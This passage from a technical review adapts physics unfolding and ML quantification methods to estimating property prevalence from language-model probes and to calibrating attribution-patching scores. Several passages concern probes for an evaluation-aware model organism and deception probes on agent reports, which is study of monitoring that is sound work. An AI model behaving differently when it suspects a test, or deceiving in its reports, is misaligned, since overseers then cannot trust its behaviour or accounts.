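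The corner does not always mark the best strength. Lima, Braseth and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Unfolding of gamma-ray Spectra for Nuclear Physics Applications*, tested the rule on simulated spectra, where they could measure the true error. The corner gave the best strength for a single peak with a penalty favouring sparse spectra, and for a continuous spectrum with a penalty favouring smooth ones. On a more complex spectrum modelled on the nucleus tin-120, the L-curve for the sparse penalty had an apparent corner at a strength of about 300, but the error rose steadily with the strength of either penalty, so it was best not to regularize.

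Cross-validation can be used to choose δ. It leaves out part of the readouts, unfolds the rest and folds the result back to predict the part left out. The best δ gives the smallest average prediction error. Three readout levels are too few for this, so it makes sense to sort the probe's raw scores into more bins than there are true levels. The physicist Volker Blobel recommended twice as many bins as true levels.

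A third criterion uses the correlations between errors in the unfolded bins. Too little regularization makes the errors of neighbouring bins go in opposite directions, and too much makes them move together. The global correlation coefficient of bin j measures how strongly its error depends on the errors in all the other bins:

ρⱼ = √(1 − 1/(Vⱼⱼ (V⁻¹)ⱼⱼ))

where V is the covariance matrix of the unfolded result. The analyst picks the strength with the lowest average ρ.

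According to Kuusela, physicists have little experience of which criterion works best in typical problems. Researchers working with probes have even less, so they should at least report how the result changes under two or three criteria.

### A comparison on a spectrum with a known answer

Schmitt compared several methods on a simulated momentum spectrum. The test data came from a curve with a width of 1.80, while the simulation used to build the response matrix had a width of 2.00. This difference shows whether a method recovers the true curve or is biased towards the simulation. Schmitt unfolded the data with each method, fitted a curve to the result, and folded the result back through the response matrix to check whether it reproduced the 4,584 recorded events.

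| Method | Events after folding back | Fitted width | Probability of a mismatch with the truth at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-by-bin correction factors | 4,521 | 2.05 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Matrix inversion | 4,584 | 1.80 ± 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Tikhonov, strength from the L-curve (0.0068) | 4,584 | 1.86 ± 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Tikhonov, strength from global correlation (0.012) | 4,584 | 1.97 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |

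Bin-by-bin correction is the simplest method and the worst in the table. It multiplies the number of readouts in each bin by the ratio of true to recorded events in the simulation. That ratio depends on how many events migrate in from other bins, and therefore on the simulated spectrum. In the probe example, the calibration set had 100 cases at each true level and produced 100 readouts at each level, so all three correction factors are 1 and the method would return (450, 345, 205) unchanged. Factors taken from a calibration set with the true proportions would give (587, 314, 98), but a researcher who knew those proportions wouldn't need the correction.

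Matrix inversion recovered the width correctly, although its histogram oscillated from bin to bin. The oscillations are part of a large but correctly estimated error, and fitting a curve with only a few parameters averages most of them out. The same effect left the average intensity of the probe readouts intact.

Schmitt considers the L-curve result acceptable and the bias of the global-correlation result unacceptable. Both results reproduced the recorded data well when folded back, so comparing them with the data in this way would not have revealed the difference. Schmitt reports that choosing the strength by global correlation gives stronger regularization than the L-curve in many other cases too.

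Two papers from 2026 suggest refinements. Croft (2026), in *Blobel's Regularized Unfolding*, revives a method that Blobel developed in the 1980s. It describes the true distribution as a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces instead of a histogram. It automatically adjusts the regularization strength until each suppressed pattern adds about one unit to the misfit, measured in squared standard errors, as expected if the patterns contain only noise. By the same reasoning, dropping (1, −2, 1) adds 0.6 units for the readouts (450, 345, 205), which looks like noise. For (320, 360, 320) it adds 3.1, which should make an analyst hesitate to drop the pattern.

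Croft simulated 1,000 datasets of 8,000 events for each of two spectra. On the spectrum with two peaks, Blobel's method had a mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0046 for Tikhonov regularization and 0.0205 for direct inversion. On the steeply falling spectrum, Blobel's method had an error of 0.076, the highest of the four methods tested, while Tikhonov's was 0.016. This contradicts Croft's conclusion that Blobel's method had the lowest error on both spectra. The method's average bias was close to zero on both, so the automatic rule seems to protect against oversmoothing but lead to more noise in some cases.

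In *Optimization-Based Unfolding in High-Energy Physics*, Gasperini, Bianco and colleagues (2026) minimized the same objective as in the three-level table, with equal weights and a second-difference penalty, but searched only among whole-number counts. They solved this problem with both a conventional optimizer and a hybrid quantum-classical one. The formulation also lets an analyst add explicit constraints. On four simulated spectra, their results were closer to the truth than those of three standard methods. However, the test was easy because they built the response matrix from the same distribution as the data. They also unfolded one dataset per spectrum and fixed the penalty's strength at 0.1 throughout. The ability to add constraints is probably more useful for probes than the reported gain in accuracy.

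### Whether true intensities are smooth

Physicists can often justify smoothness from theory, because many of the processes they study produce continuous spectra. No similar theory guarantees that an internal property of a language model has a smooth distribution across a set of prompts. If the set mixes ordinary requests with deliberate attacks, the distribution could well have two peaks. If the property is rare, most prompts will be at zero. In three of the four prompt sets used with the evaluation-awareness model organism, the model marked fewer than 15% of prompts as tests, so the distribution of awareness on a graded scale would probably have a tall spike at the low end.

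A probe blurs the true distribution of intensities, so the histogram of its readouts can look smooth even when the true distribution is not. Evidence about the true shape therefore has to come from labelled cases.

Bunse, Moreo and colleagues (2023) ran the closest published test on language-model activations in *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification*. They estimated how book reviews divide among one to five stars, using a linear classifier on the internal representations of RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task. They measured error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how far the estimated shares would have to move along the star scale to match the true shares. On realistic samples, counting the classifier's predictions gave an average error of 0.0295. Correcting with the response matrix reduced it to 0.0166, with or without a smoothness penalty.

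The same penalty did help with particle energies from a telescope, sorted into 12 bins, where it lowered the error from 0.0211 to 0.0140. The results probably differ because an accurate classifier with five levels has no very weak patterns to stabilize. The unpenalized correction also required the shares to be nonnegative and add up to one, which may have been enough regularization for the reviews.

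Bunse and colleagues argue that distributions over ordered levels are usually smooth. They measure jaggedness by summing the squared second differences of the shares of cases at each level and scaling the result to run from 0 to 1. Star ratings in 28 categories of Amazon products scored between 0.007 and 0.037. A rare property with 90% of cases at the lowest of five levels and 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% at the levels above scores 0.12, more than three times the highest score for the ratings. Their argument is convincing for ratings, but it doesn't extend to rare properties.

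A spike at zero is harder to recover than two peaks. Blobel's method recovered both peaks in Croft's test, but they were two and three times as wide as the blur, and a spike is narrower than any blur. Suppose the true counts are (900, 50, 50), which gives expected readouts of (560, 305, 135). Dropping the pattern (1, −2, 1) from the true counts leaves (758, 333, −92). If the analyst also rules out negative counts, the closest straight-line histogram with 1,000 cases is (667, 333, 0), which puts the property in a third of the cases when only a tenth have it.

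### What could replace smoothness

Ruling out negative counts is always justified, but it may not be enough. The inverted result (520, 450, 30) has no negative counts, so the constraint would not correct its error of 150 weak cases. The constraint helps most when many levels are nearly empty, because direct inversion then tends to produce negative counts.

Using fewer levels removes the unstable patterns. Merging weak and strong into "present" reduces the standard error of the number of absent cases in the original example from 83 to 39. But merging also introduces the wide-bin bias described earlier, because the calibration set had equal numbers of weak and strong cases, while the population has three weak cases for every strong one. The merged correction therefore gives 35% present on average when the truth is 40%.

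A labelled pilot sample allows a better penalty. Suppose 85% of the pilot cases are absent and 7.5% are at each of the other levels. The researcher can then use Höcker and Kartvelishvili's penalty, which smooths the ratio of the solution to the pilot distribution, so the solution keeps the pilot's spike at "absent" while the readouts adjust its height. Even at full strength, inversion with this penalty turns the readouts (560, 305, 135) into about (894, 62, 44), close to the true (900, 50, 50).

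If the researcher knows the shape of the distribution apart from a few numbers, the data only have to determine those numbers. Lima and colleagues discuss earlier work in which physicists resolved gamma-ray peaks more finely than the detector's resolution seemed to allow. The physicists could do this because they already knew that the spectrum consisted of separate peaks, and the approach fails for continuous spectra. For a probe, the known shape might be a spike at zero plus equal numbers of weak and strong cases, so the only unknown is the share of cases with the property. From 1,000 readouts, a fit would estimate a true share of 10% with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for direct inversion.

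The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed shape. If all the cases with the property were weak, the same fit would return about 6% instead of 10%. The expected readouts would be (570, 310, 120) and the fitted ones about (575, 303, 122), a difference too small to detect with 1,000 cases.

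## Iterative Bayesian unfolding and its machine-learning versions

Tikhonov regularization estimates the true histogram in a single calculation. Iterative Bayesian unfolding, one of the most widely used methods in particle physics, instead starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Physicists also name the method after Giulio D'Agostini, who described it in 1995.

### One step of the iteration

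Each step folds the current guess through the response matrix, compares the result with the observed readouts, and shares the discrepancy out over the true levels:

λⱼ(new) = (λⱼ / εⱼ) Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ yᵢ / μᵢ, where μᵢ = Σₗ Kᵢₗ λₗ

The folded guess μᵢ is the number of cases we would expect to be read at level i if the guess λ were right. The ratio yᵢ/μᵢ is above 1 where the data contain more readouts than expected. The update multiplies the guess for each true level j by an average of these ratios, weighted by Kᵢⱼ so that the readouts level j usually produces count most. Dividing by the efficiency εⱼ corrects for cases the detector misses. For a probe that grades every case, εⱼ is 1.

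The three-level probe gave 450 absent, 345 weak and 205 strong readouts, and the calculation starts from a flat guess of 333.3 cases at each level. Folding this guess predicts 333.3 readouts at each level, so the ratios of observed to predicted readouts are 1.35, 1.035 and 0.615. The absent level is multiplied by 0.6 × 1.35 + 0.3 × 1.035 + 0.1 × 0.615 = 1.182, which raises it to 394. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for the population in which most cases are weak.

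| Steps | Truth (600, 300, 100), readouts (450, 345, 205) | Truth (200, 600, 200), readouts (320, 360, 320) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (333, 333, 333) | (333, 333, 333) |
| 1 | (394, 334.5, 271.5) | (332, 336, 332) |
| 2 | (441, 330.5, 228) | (331, 339, 331) |
| 10 | (578, 301, 121) | (320, 359, 320) |
| No limit | (520, 450, 30) | (200, 600, 200) |

Each step multiplies the current estimates by non-negative numbers, so they never become negative, and a level that starts at zero stays at zero.

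### Stopping early

If the iteration runs long enough, it ends at the directly inverted answer in both columns, including the noise in the first. Stopping early regularizes the result. The first step from the flat start covers 25% of the distance to the final answer for the pattern (1, 0, −1), but only 1% for (1, −2, 1). These fractions are the squares of the two patterns' multipliers, 0.5 and 0.1. Each later step covers roughly the same fraction of the remaining distance, so stopping early keeps the poorly measured pattern close to the starting guess.

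The effect on accuracy depends on the true population. After ten steps, the estimate is close to the first population, which contains little of the weak pattern. For the second population, the estimate is still almost identical to the raw readouts.

The starting guess therefore matters as much as the choice of penalty did. For the population with a spike at zero, (900, 50, 50), five steps from a flat start give (675, 251, 74), while five steps from a pilot estimate of (850, 75, 75) give (874, 68, 58).

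The right number of steps depends on the data, as does the right penalty strength. Kuusela cites a default of four steps in RooUnfold, a common physics package. For the first column, four steps would give (505, 319, 176), which overcounts the strong cases by 76.

*PyUnfold* (Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias, 2018) describes a Python package that can stop iterating automatically when a statistical test finds little difference between successive estimates. Such a rule can stop much too soon, because a small change between steps may only mean that the iteration is slow. In the second column, the weak count rises by less than three cases per step, well within its random error, while it is still more than 250 cases short.

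Their package can also fit a smooth curve to each estimate before the next step, which brings back the assumption that the true distribution is smooth.

### Is it Bayesian?

The name "iterative Bayesian unfolding" comes from reading the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule. If the current guess is right, a case read at level i is truly at level j with probability Kᵢⱼλⱼ/μᵢ. Under the flat guess, 60% of the absent readouts, 30% of the weak ones and 10% of the strong ones come from truly absent cases, which gives an estimate of 270 + 103.5 + 20.5 = 394 truly absent cases, as before. Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias therefore call the starting guess a prior and the result a Bayesian best estimate.

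Kuusela calls the name "an unfortunate misnomer". The update is an expectation-maximization algorithm, a general method for finding the maximum likelihood estimate, which here is the histogram that makes the observed readouts most probable. No step can lower that probability. William Richardson published the same iteration for optics in 1972 and Leon Lucy for astronomy in 1974. Researchers in medical tomography rediscovered it in 1982, and other particle physicists used it before D'Agostini.

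Kuusela's argument is stronger. A Bayesian analysis uses the data once to update a prior, but the second step here takes as its "prior" an estimate that already contains the data. Reusing the data also affects the error bars. Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias explain that D'Agostini's original error formula treats each step's starting guess as independent of the readouts, which is true only in the first step. Their package uses a later correction to the formula.

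Fully Bayesian unfolding applies Bayes' rule once. The analyst chooses a prior probability for every possible histogram, and the method returns a posterior, which is the probability of each histogram given the readouts. *Fully Bayesian Unfolding with Regularization* (Baron, 2019) uses a prior that favours small second differences and obtains a separate posterior for each bin by averaging over the possible values of the others. With such a prior, the most probable histogram given the readouts is the penalized maximum likelihood estimate, so the Bayesian version still assumes smoothness, but it also gives the full range of plausible histograms.

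For the readouts (450, 345, 205), a prior that treats all nonnegative histograms as equally likely gives a posterior mean of roughly (560, 370, 70). The posterior standard deviation of the weak count is about 110, which fairly reflects how little the readouts constrain it. Neither the ten-step estimate nor the final one includes a measure of this uncertainty.

*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) also treats the response matrix as unknown. If 60 of 100 calibration cases support an entry, its value is taken to be near 0.60, and the uncertainty carries through to the result. If two columns of the matrix are identical, the matrix cannot be inverted, but the method still gives a posterior, which stays wide for those levels. The method suits probes because their calibration sets are often small.

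In simulations with five classes, the most probable estimates from the posteriors were about as accurate as estimates from matrix inversion. They were more accurate than matrix inversion when the classifier had fewer possible outputs than there were classes. The comparison covered only single best estimates, so it did not test whether the posteriors had the right width.

### OmniFold: unfolding without bins

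Binned methods become impractical when the response depends on several variables. Five levels of intensity, ten ranges of text length and twenty topics make 1,000 true bins, more than the number of cases in many calibration sets. *OmniFold* (Andreassen, Komiske and colleagues, 2019) replaces the bins with classifiers.

OmniFold starts from simulated events, each with a true value and the reading the detector would give. It weights the events so that the simulation as a whole matches the real data, leaving the true values and readings unchanged. For a probe, the calibration set would replace the simulation.

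The weights come from a useful property of classifiers. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell two equally large samples, A and B, apart, and gives a certain case a probability f of coming from A. Such cases are then f/(1 − f) times as common in A as in B. If f is 0.75, giving the case in B a weight of 3 makes up the difference. Each iteration uses this property twice:

1. A classifier compares the readouts in the calibration set with those in the population. Its output gives each calibration case a weight that makes the two sets of readouts match.
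2. Cases with the same true value now have different weights, because the probe happened to read them differently. A second classifier, which sees only the true values, compares the calibration set with and without the new weights. This replaces each case's weight with the average for its true value.

The next iteration starts from these averaged weights. In the three-level example, the calibration set has 100 readouts at each level, so the first classifier should learn weights of 4.5, 3.45 and 2.05 to match the population. Of the 100 truly absent cases, 60 get a weight of 4.5, 30 get 3.45 and 10 get 2.05. Their average weight is 3.94, so together they count as 394 cases, the same as after one D'Agostini step. *A Practical Guide to Unbinned Unfolding* (Canelli, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the two methods are mathematically equivalent on binned data.

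Andreassen and colleagues tested OmniFold on jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. They used about 1.6 million events from each of two simulators and treated one simulator's events as the real data. OmniFold used all the particles in each jet, while D'Agostini's method unfolded one property at a time. For the jet's mass, OmniFold's error was 2.77 and D'Agostini's was 9.31, where 0 is a perfect match with the truth. The starting simulation's error was 3.62, so D'Agostini's method made the match worse. OmniFold was more accurate than D'Agostini's method on five of the six properties, but on the sixth, a momentum fraction, its error was 0.68 and D'Agostini's was 0.37.

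### What OmniFold could do for probes

With OmniFold, a researcher could unfold a probe's scores together with the variables that affect them. The readouts could include scores from several layers. Text length and topic are known exactly, so they could be included in both the readouts and the true values. This would help with the probes in *AgentDecept*, whose false positive rate probably rises with transcript length. The researcher could then use the weighted calibration set to study a subset, such as long transcripts about finance, without unfolding again.

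The main requirement is a set of paired cases that covers the population. Weighting can increase the influence of rare cases but can't supply missing ones, so if the calibration set contains no long transcripts, OmniFold can't recover the distribution among them. *Reweighting Adversarial Networks for Unbinned Unfolding* (Qureshi, Desai and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement for the readouts but still needs the true values to overlap. It also replaces the iterations with a single training run, in which one network adjusts the weights while another is trained to detect remaining differences between the weighted simulation and the data.

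The response must transfer too, and every pair needs a known true value, which rules out evaluation awareness in ordinary use.

More variables don't guarantee a better result. *Machine Learning-Assisted Unfolding for Neutrino Cross-section Measurements with the OmniFold Technique* found no strict improvement in fit over a conventional method, and its dataset was limited. In *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, OmniFold gave a slightly larger uncertainty from the unfolding than D'Agostini's method did for properties of the jets' internal structure.

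OmniFold also needs a stopping rule. Most of the eleven analyses that Canelli and colleagues reviewed used about five iterations, but 20 to 40 were preferable in the neutrino study. Training the classifiers adds further regularization, which is harder to control. In an example from Kuusela, one combination of network and training schedule performed poorly on features about as wide as the blur.

Computing time would probably matter less for probes than for physics, and the shortage of labelled cases is the more serious obstacle. In physics, a single unfolding usually took one to four hours on one graphics processor. The largest analysis used about 25,000 processor-hours because it repeated the training many times to estimate uncertainties. A few hundred calibration cases with a handful of variables don't need a large neural network. For tabular data, *Tools for Unbinned Unfolding* (2025) recommends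 boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees.

### The same problem under another name

Machine-learning researchers also study this problem, under the name quantification, which means estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled cases. When the classes have an order, as star ratings do, the task is called ordinal quantification. Bunse and colleagues explain that this is the same task as unfolding a histogram, with a classifier as the detector and its table of errors as the response matrix. Physicists had worked on it since at least the 1980s, but researchers in the two fields did not know of each other's methods. Bunse pointed out the connection in 2022.

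One of the best-known quantification methods, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002, is a close relative of D'Agostini's. It uses the probabilities that a classifier gives for each case instead of counts of readouts:

pⱼ(new) = average over all cases x of (pⱼ/πⱼ) sⱼ(x) / Σₗ (pₗ/πₗ) sₗ(x)

Here sⱼ(x) is the classifier's probability that case x belongs to class j, πⱼ is the share of class j in the calibration data, and pⱼ is the current estimate of its share in the population. Suppose half the calibration cases have a property, the current estimate for the population is 10%, and the classifier gives one case an 80% probability of having it. The method multiplies the 80% by 0.1/0.5 and the remaining 20% by 0.9/0.5, which gives 0.16 and 0.36. The revised probability is 0.16/0.52, or 31%. The method then averages the revised probabilities to get the next estimate.

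The two updates are identical if the classifier's probabilities depend only on the level of the readout and come from the calibration set by Bayes' rule. Then sⱼ is proportional to Kᵢⱼπⱼ, the πⱼ cancels, and Kᵢⱼpⱼ remains, as in D'Agostini's formula. Saerens' version has the advantage that it can use each case's exact score, so a barely positive case counts for less than a clear one.

### Physics methods on reviews and telescope data

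Bunse and colleagues compared methods from both fields on the book reviews and telescope data described earlier. They trained each classifier on 20,000 cases and drew 5,000 test samples of 1,000 cases each. In one version of the test, every possible mix of classes was equally likely, and in another the mixes were realistic. The table gives the average error, on the same scale as before.

| Method | Reviews, realistic | Reviews, any mix | Telescope, realistic | Telescope, any mix |
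|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the classifier's predictions | 0.0295 | 0.0534 | 0.0574 | 0.0422 |
| Response matrix, no penalty | 0.0166 | 0.0306 | 0.0211 | 0.0259 |
| D'Agostini, with smoothing | 0.0167 | 0.0311 | 0.0137 | 0.0207 |
| Blobel's regularized unfolding | 0.0166 | 0.0301 | 0.0131 | 0.0224 |
| Saerens | 0.0145 | 0.0217 | 0.0126 | 0.0192 |
| Saerens, with D'Agostini's smoothing | 0.0145 | 0.0194 | 0.0118 | 0.0187 |

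Every correction was much better than counting. Like the smoothness penalty, the two physics methods helped mainly with the telescope data. Saerens' method beat both in all four columns, probably because the physics methods used only the predicted class of each case and not the classifier's confidence. A researcher who uses D'Agostini's method on a probe can recover some of the confidence information by sorting the raw scores into many narrow bins.

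Combining the two traditions worked best overall. Smoothing improved Saerens' method in three of the four columns and made no difference in the fourth. Adding a smoothness penalty to a response matrix built from the classifier's probabilities gave the lowest error on realistic telescope data, 0.0095.

The results for reviews are encouraging for probes, but few probes have 20,000 labelled cases or read a model fine-tuned for the task. The researchers also built the test samples by changing only the mix of classes, so the label-shift assumption held by design.

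### Whether a probe's probabilities can be trusted

Saerens' method doesn't use a response matrix and instead assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. Neural networks are often miscalibrated, and the effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and half its calibration cases have the property. A calibrated probe would assign a probability of 80% to flagged cases and 20% to unflagged ones. In a population where 10% of cases have the property, the probe flags 26%, and Saerens' method correctly returns 10%. If the probe is overconfident and assigns 95% and 5% instead, the method returns 23%. D'Agostini's method would still return 10%, because it uses the measured error rates rather than the probe's probabilities.

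Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, show how to correct the probabilities with held-out labelled cases. Temperature scaling, the popular remedy, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number. This can reduce overconfidence but still leave some classes too probable on average. Adding a separate correction for each class removes most of that bias. For a yes-or-no probe, the method amounts to fitting a logistic curve to the raw scores. Alexandari et al. also recommend setting πⱼ to the average calibrated probability in the held-out data, because otherwise the estimate can change even when the population hasn't. In their tests on images, Saerens' method with these corrections outperformed newer methods based on the response matrix.

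Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) try to weaken the requirement in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. Their method starts from the cases the classifier is most confident about, then adjusts the rest one at a time. It uses only the most probable class for each case, so the exact probabilities matter less. It outperformed Saerens' method on two standard image datasets. But it assumes that the classifier is confident about most cases and nearly always right about those, which is unlike a weak probe.

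The score between 0 and 1 from a linear probe trained by logistic regression is not necessarily a calibrated probability for the unit the researcher wants to count. Even if each token's score from the *AgentDecept* probes were calibrated, the highest of several thousand would not be the probability that the report is misleading. To estimate that probability, the researcher has to fit a logistic curve to labelled transcripts.

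The calibration also has to remain valid when the model changes. After an update like the one that multiplied false positives in Shire and Kim's tests on Mistral-7B, Saerens' method would count much of the increase in false positives as a rise in harmful prompts. D'Agostini's method would produce the same error with the old response matrix.

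## Calibrating attribution scores against real interventions

Probes for a model's internal states are hard to calibrate because often nobody knows the true values. Attribution scores are easier to calibrate because they predict how much changing a component would change the output, and a researcher who can run the model can make that change and measure the result.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

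A common test prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which a model should continue with "Bob". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. A model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and researchers measure its preference for "Bob" by subtracting the logit for "Alice" from the logit for "Bob".

In activation patching, they run the model on this prompt and on a contrasting one, for example with the names swapped. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the contrasting prompt, let the later layers recompute, and record the change in preference. If M is the preference, h is the component's activation and δ is the difference between its two values, the effect is

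Δ = M(h + δ) − M(h)

This takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from the gradient, the slope of M with respect to each activation. One backward pass computes the slopes for all components, and multiplying each slope by δ gives the estimated effect.

The estimate is exact only if M follows a straight line between h and h + δ. Suppose that moving an activation by s changes the preference by s − 0.2s². The slope at the start is 1, so attribution patching predicts changes of 1 for s = 1 and 2 for s = 2. The real changes are 0.8 and 1.2. In general, the error is

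Δ − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves.

Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) compared the estimates with real interventions in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Zhang and Wang also calculated the curvature term and added it to the estimate, either once or in five smaller steps along the path from h to h + δ.

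| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall of facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

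The curvature correction works well when the remainder is small. In Pythia-410M the remainder was large, and a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left most of the error. The curvature also depends mostly on how the later layers respond, so it can't be determined from the component alone. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, with almost no correlation between the two.

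### Correcting many scores with a few interventions

Unlike the probes in earlier sections, real interventions provide true values on the same prompts the researcher wants to study, so the response doesn't have to transfer from a separate calibration set. The remaining obstacle is the compute needed to intervene on every component, so it makes sense to intervene on a sample and use the errors found there to correct the other components' attribution scores. Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea.

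Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this calibration on individual neurons. For each prompt, they made 256 real interventions per layer, some on a sample of neurons spread across large and small estimates and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. They used the median error in the sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this left 17 to 26% less error than using the same computing time entirely on the largest estimates. The method also worked in a model with 32 billion parameters.

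The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the total error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on indirect objects in Gemma-2-9B.

A component's errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so its average error on a few prompts may help correct its average score on many others. This correction reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that selection bias caused the increase, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true average error. For example, if the true error is 0.3, a correction of 0.5 reduces the size of the error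 to 0.2, but one of 0.7 increases it to 0.4.

### Measuring several components at once

Vijay Erramilli's *Mechanistic Tomography*, from August 2026, describes all these measurements with one equation:

y = Ax + w

The vector x holds the unknown effects of the components. Each row of A records how much one intervention changes each component, y holds the measured responses, and w holds everything the linear prediction misses. Patching one component at a time makes A the identity matrix, so each response directly measures one component's effect.

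An intervention can also change several components together. Suppose moving heads 2 and 5 up by one unit each raises the preference by 0.8, and moving head 2 up and head 5 down by one unit each raises it by 0.2. The equations x₂ + x₅ = 0.8 and x₂ − x₅ = 0.2 give effects of 0.5 for head 2 and 0.3 for head 5. If the researcher always moved both heads by the same amount in the same direction, their columns in A would be identical, and no amount of data could separate their effects. The same problem occurs when a response matrix has equal columns.

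Combined interventions save work when only a few components matter. Erramilli tested this on a small transformer with 32 candidate components, four of which accounted for 98.4% of the squared effects. Sparse recovery, which looks for a solution with few nonzero effects, needed 12 combined interventions to predict the responses to new ones with an R² of 0.935. A method that didn't assume sparsity needed 32, as many as patching every component separately.

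The equation looks like the folding equation, μ = Kλ + b, but in particle physics K is a property of the detector and the counting noise is well understood. Here the researcher chooses A, and a different choice also changes w, because the network's curvature has more effect when an intervention is larger or broader.

### How large a step to take

To estimate the slope from real interventions, a researcher moves the activation by a small step ε and divides the change in output by ε. Erramilli shows that the error in the result is at most

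aε + τ/ε + ν

The three parts have different causes:

- aε comes from curvature. The constant a is half the maximum curvature times the average squared length of the activation change when ε is 1.
- τ/ε comes from errors in the measured change in output, such as rounding, that don't cancel between the original and altered runs. Dividing by a small ε magnifies them.
- ν is the remaining sampling error from using a limited number of prompts.

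A large step makes the curvature term large, and a tiny step magnifies the error in the output. Setting the derivative of aε + τ/ε to zero gives a − τ/ε² = 0, so the best step is

ε = √(τ/a)

With a = 2 and τ = 0.0002, the best step is 0.01, and the first two terms add up to 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. A step ten times larger or smaller raises that sum to 0.2 + 0.002 = 0.202.

This step size is best for estimating the slope, but many claims are about the effect of replacing an activation completely, which includes the curvature. For those claims, the researcher should measure at full size, or use the slope as a first estimate and calibrate it. Erramilli's experiments did not measure a or τ, so the formula is more useful for designing a study than for calculating the exact step size.

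### How many numbers the correction needs

Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of adjustable corrections that reduces the error on new interventions to an acceptable level. Suppose attribution patching predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 for three components, and real interventions give 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. Multiplying every prediction by 0.6 corrects all three. If the same factor also works for interventions that weren't used to choose it, the calibration dimension is one.

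Now suppose the interventions give 0.6, 1.2 and 0.3. No single gain fits all three. The least-squares gain is 0.28, which predicts 0.28, 0.56 and 0.84. A separate gain for the third component would reproduce the three numbers, but fitting it only measures that component again. If the corrected scores then fail on new interventions, more data of the same kind would only give the best of a set of bad fits. The model needs terms for interactions between components, or a new basis, meaning a different division of the network into components.

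Erramilli tested a single gain correction in the same small transformer, which had learned to predict sequences from two hidden random processes. At the larger of two intervention sizes, the network's response levelled off and attribution patching overestimated the effects, with an R² of 0.818 on new interventions. Rescaling the scores by one fitted gain raised R² to 0.960, close to the 0.969 that sparse recovery reached by estimating the effects from scratch. These R² values are averages over nine combinations of test sequences and intervention designs. Eight calibration interventions were enough for the correction to reach an R² of 0.948. All the results come from a single trained model.

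On the Alice and Bob task, calibrating GPT-2's scores requires accounting for interactions between heads. Earlier work had identified three primary heads that promote the right name, eight backup heads that do the same when the primary ones fail, and two negative heads that suppress names other heads have copied. On one prompt template, removing the primary heads lowered the preference for Bob by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, rather than the 0.813 expected if the effects simply added up, so the backups matter more when the primary heads are gone.

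The interaction between the primary and negative heads was even larger. Averaged over eight prompt conditions, removing the negative heads raised the preference for Bob by 2.270, but removing both groups raised it by only 0.136. Without the primary heads, the negative heads have much less of the copied name to suppress. Erramilli first predicted the effect of removing other combinations of heads by adding up the groups' separate effects, which gave an R² of 0.752. Adding a term for the primary–negative interaction raised this to 0.887, while a primary–backup term raised it only to 0.774. Neither result fully explains the circuit, since a three-way interaction remained after accounting for all the pairwise ones.

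Erramilli moved Qwen-2.5-7B's activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and recorded the model's preference for refusing a request over complying. A calibrated additive model predicted the responses to 128 new combinations with an R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 pairwise terms left the R² at 0.983 or 0.984 and produced no detectable reduction in the average error. These results support using the additive model to predict refusals under these interventions, but they don't identify the mechanism behind the refusals, because the predictions were checked only against Qwen's output.

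### An attribution three times too large

Some attribution scores can be checked against a known total. A transformer keeps a running sum of activations, called the residual stream, to which each block of attention heads and each MLP block (a layer of neurons) adds its output. The contributions along any direction should therefore add up to the actual value in the stream. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson found that the calculated contributions to the refusal direction added up to 3.05 times the actual value, which is the threefold overstatement mentioned earlier.

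The error arose because OLMo-3 normalizes a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the usual calculation omits this step. Llama and Qwen models instead normalize the block's input and add its raw output. The program's original check only required the total to be at least 0.90 times the actual value, so a ratio of 3.05 passed. Requiring a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 catches the error.

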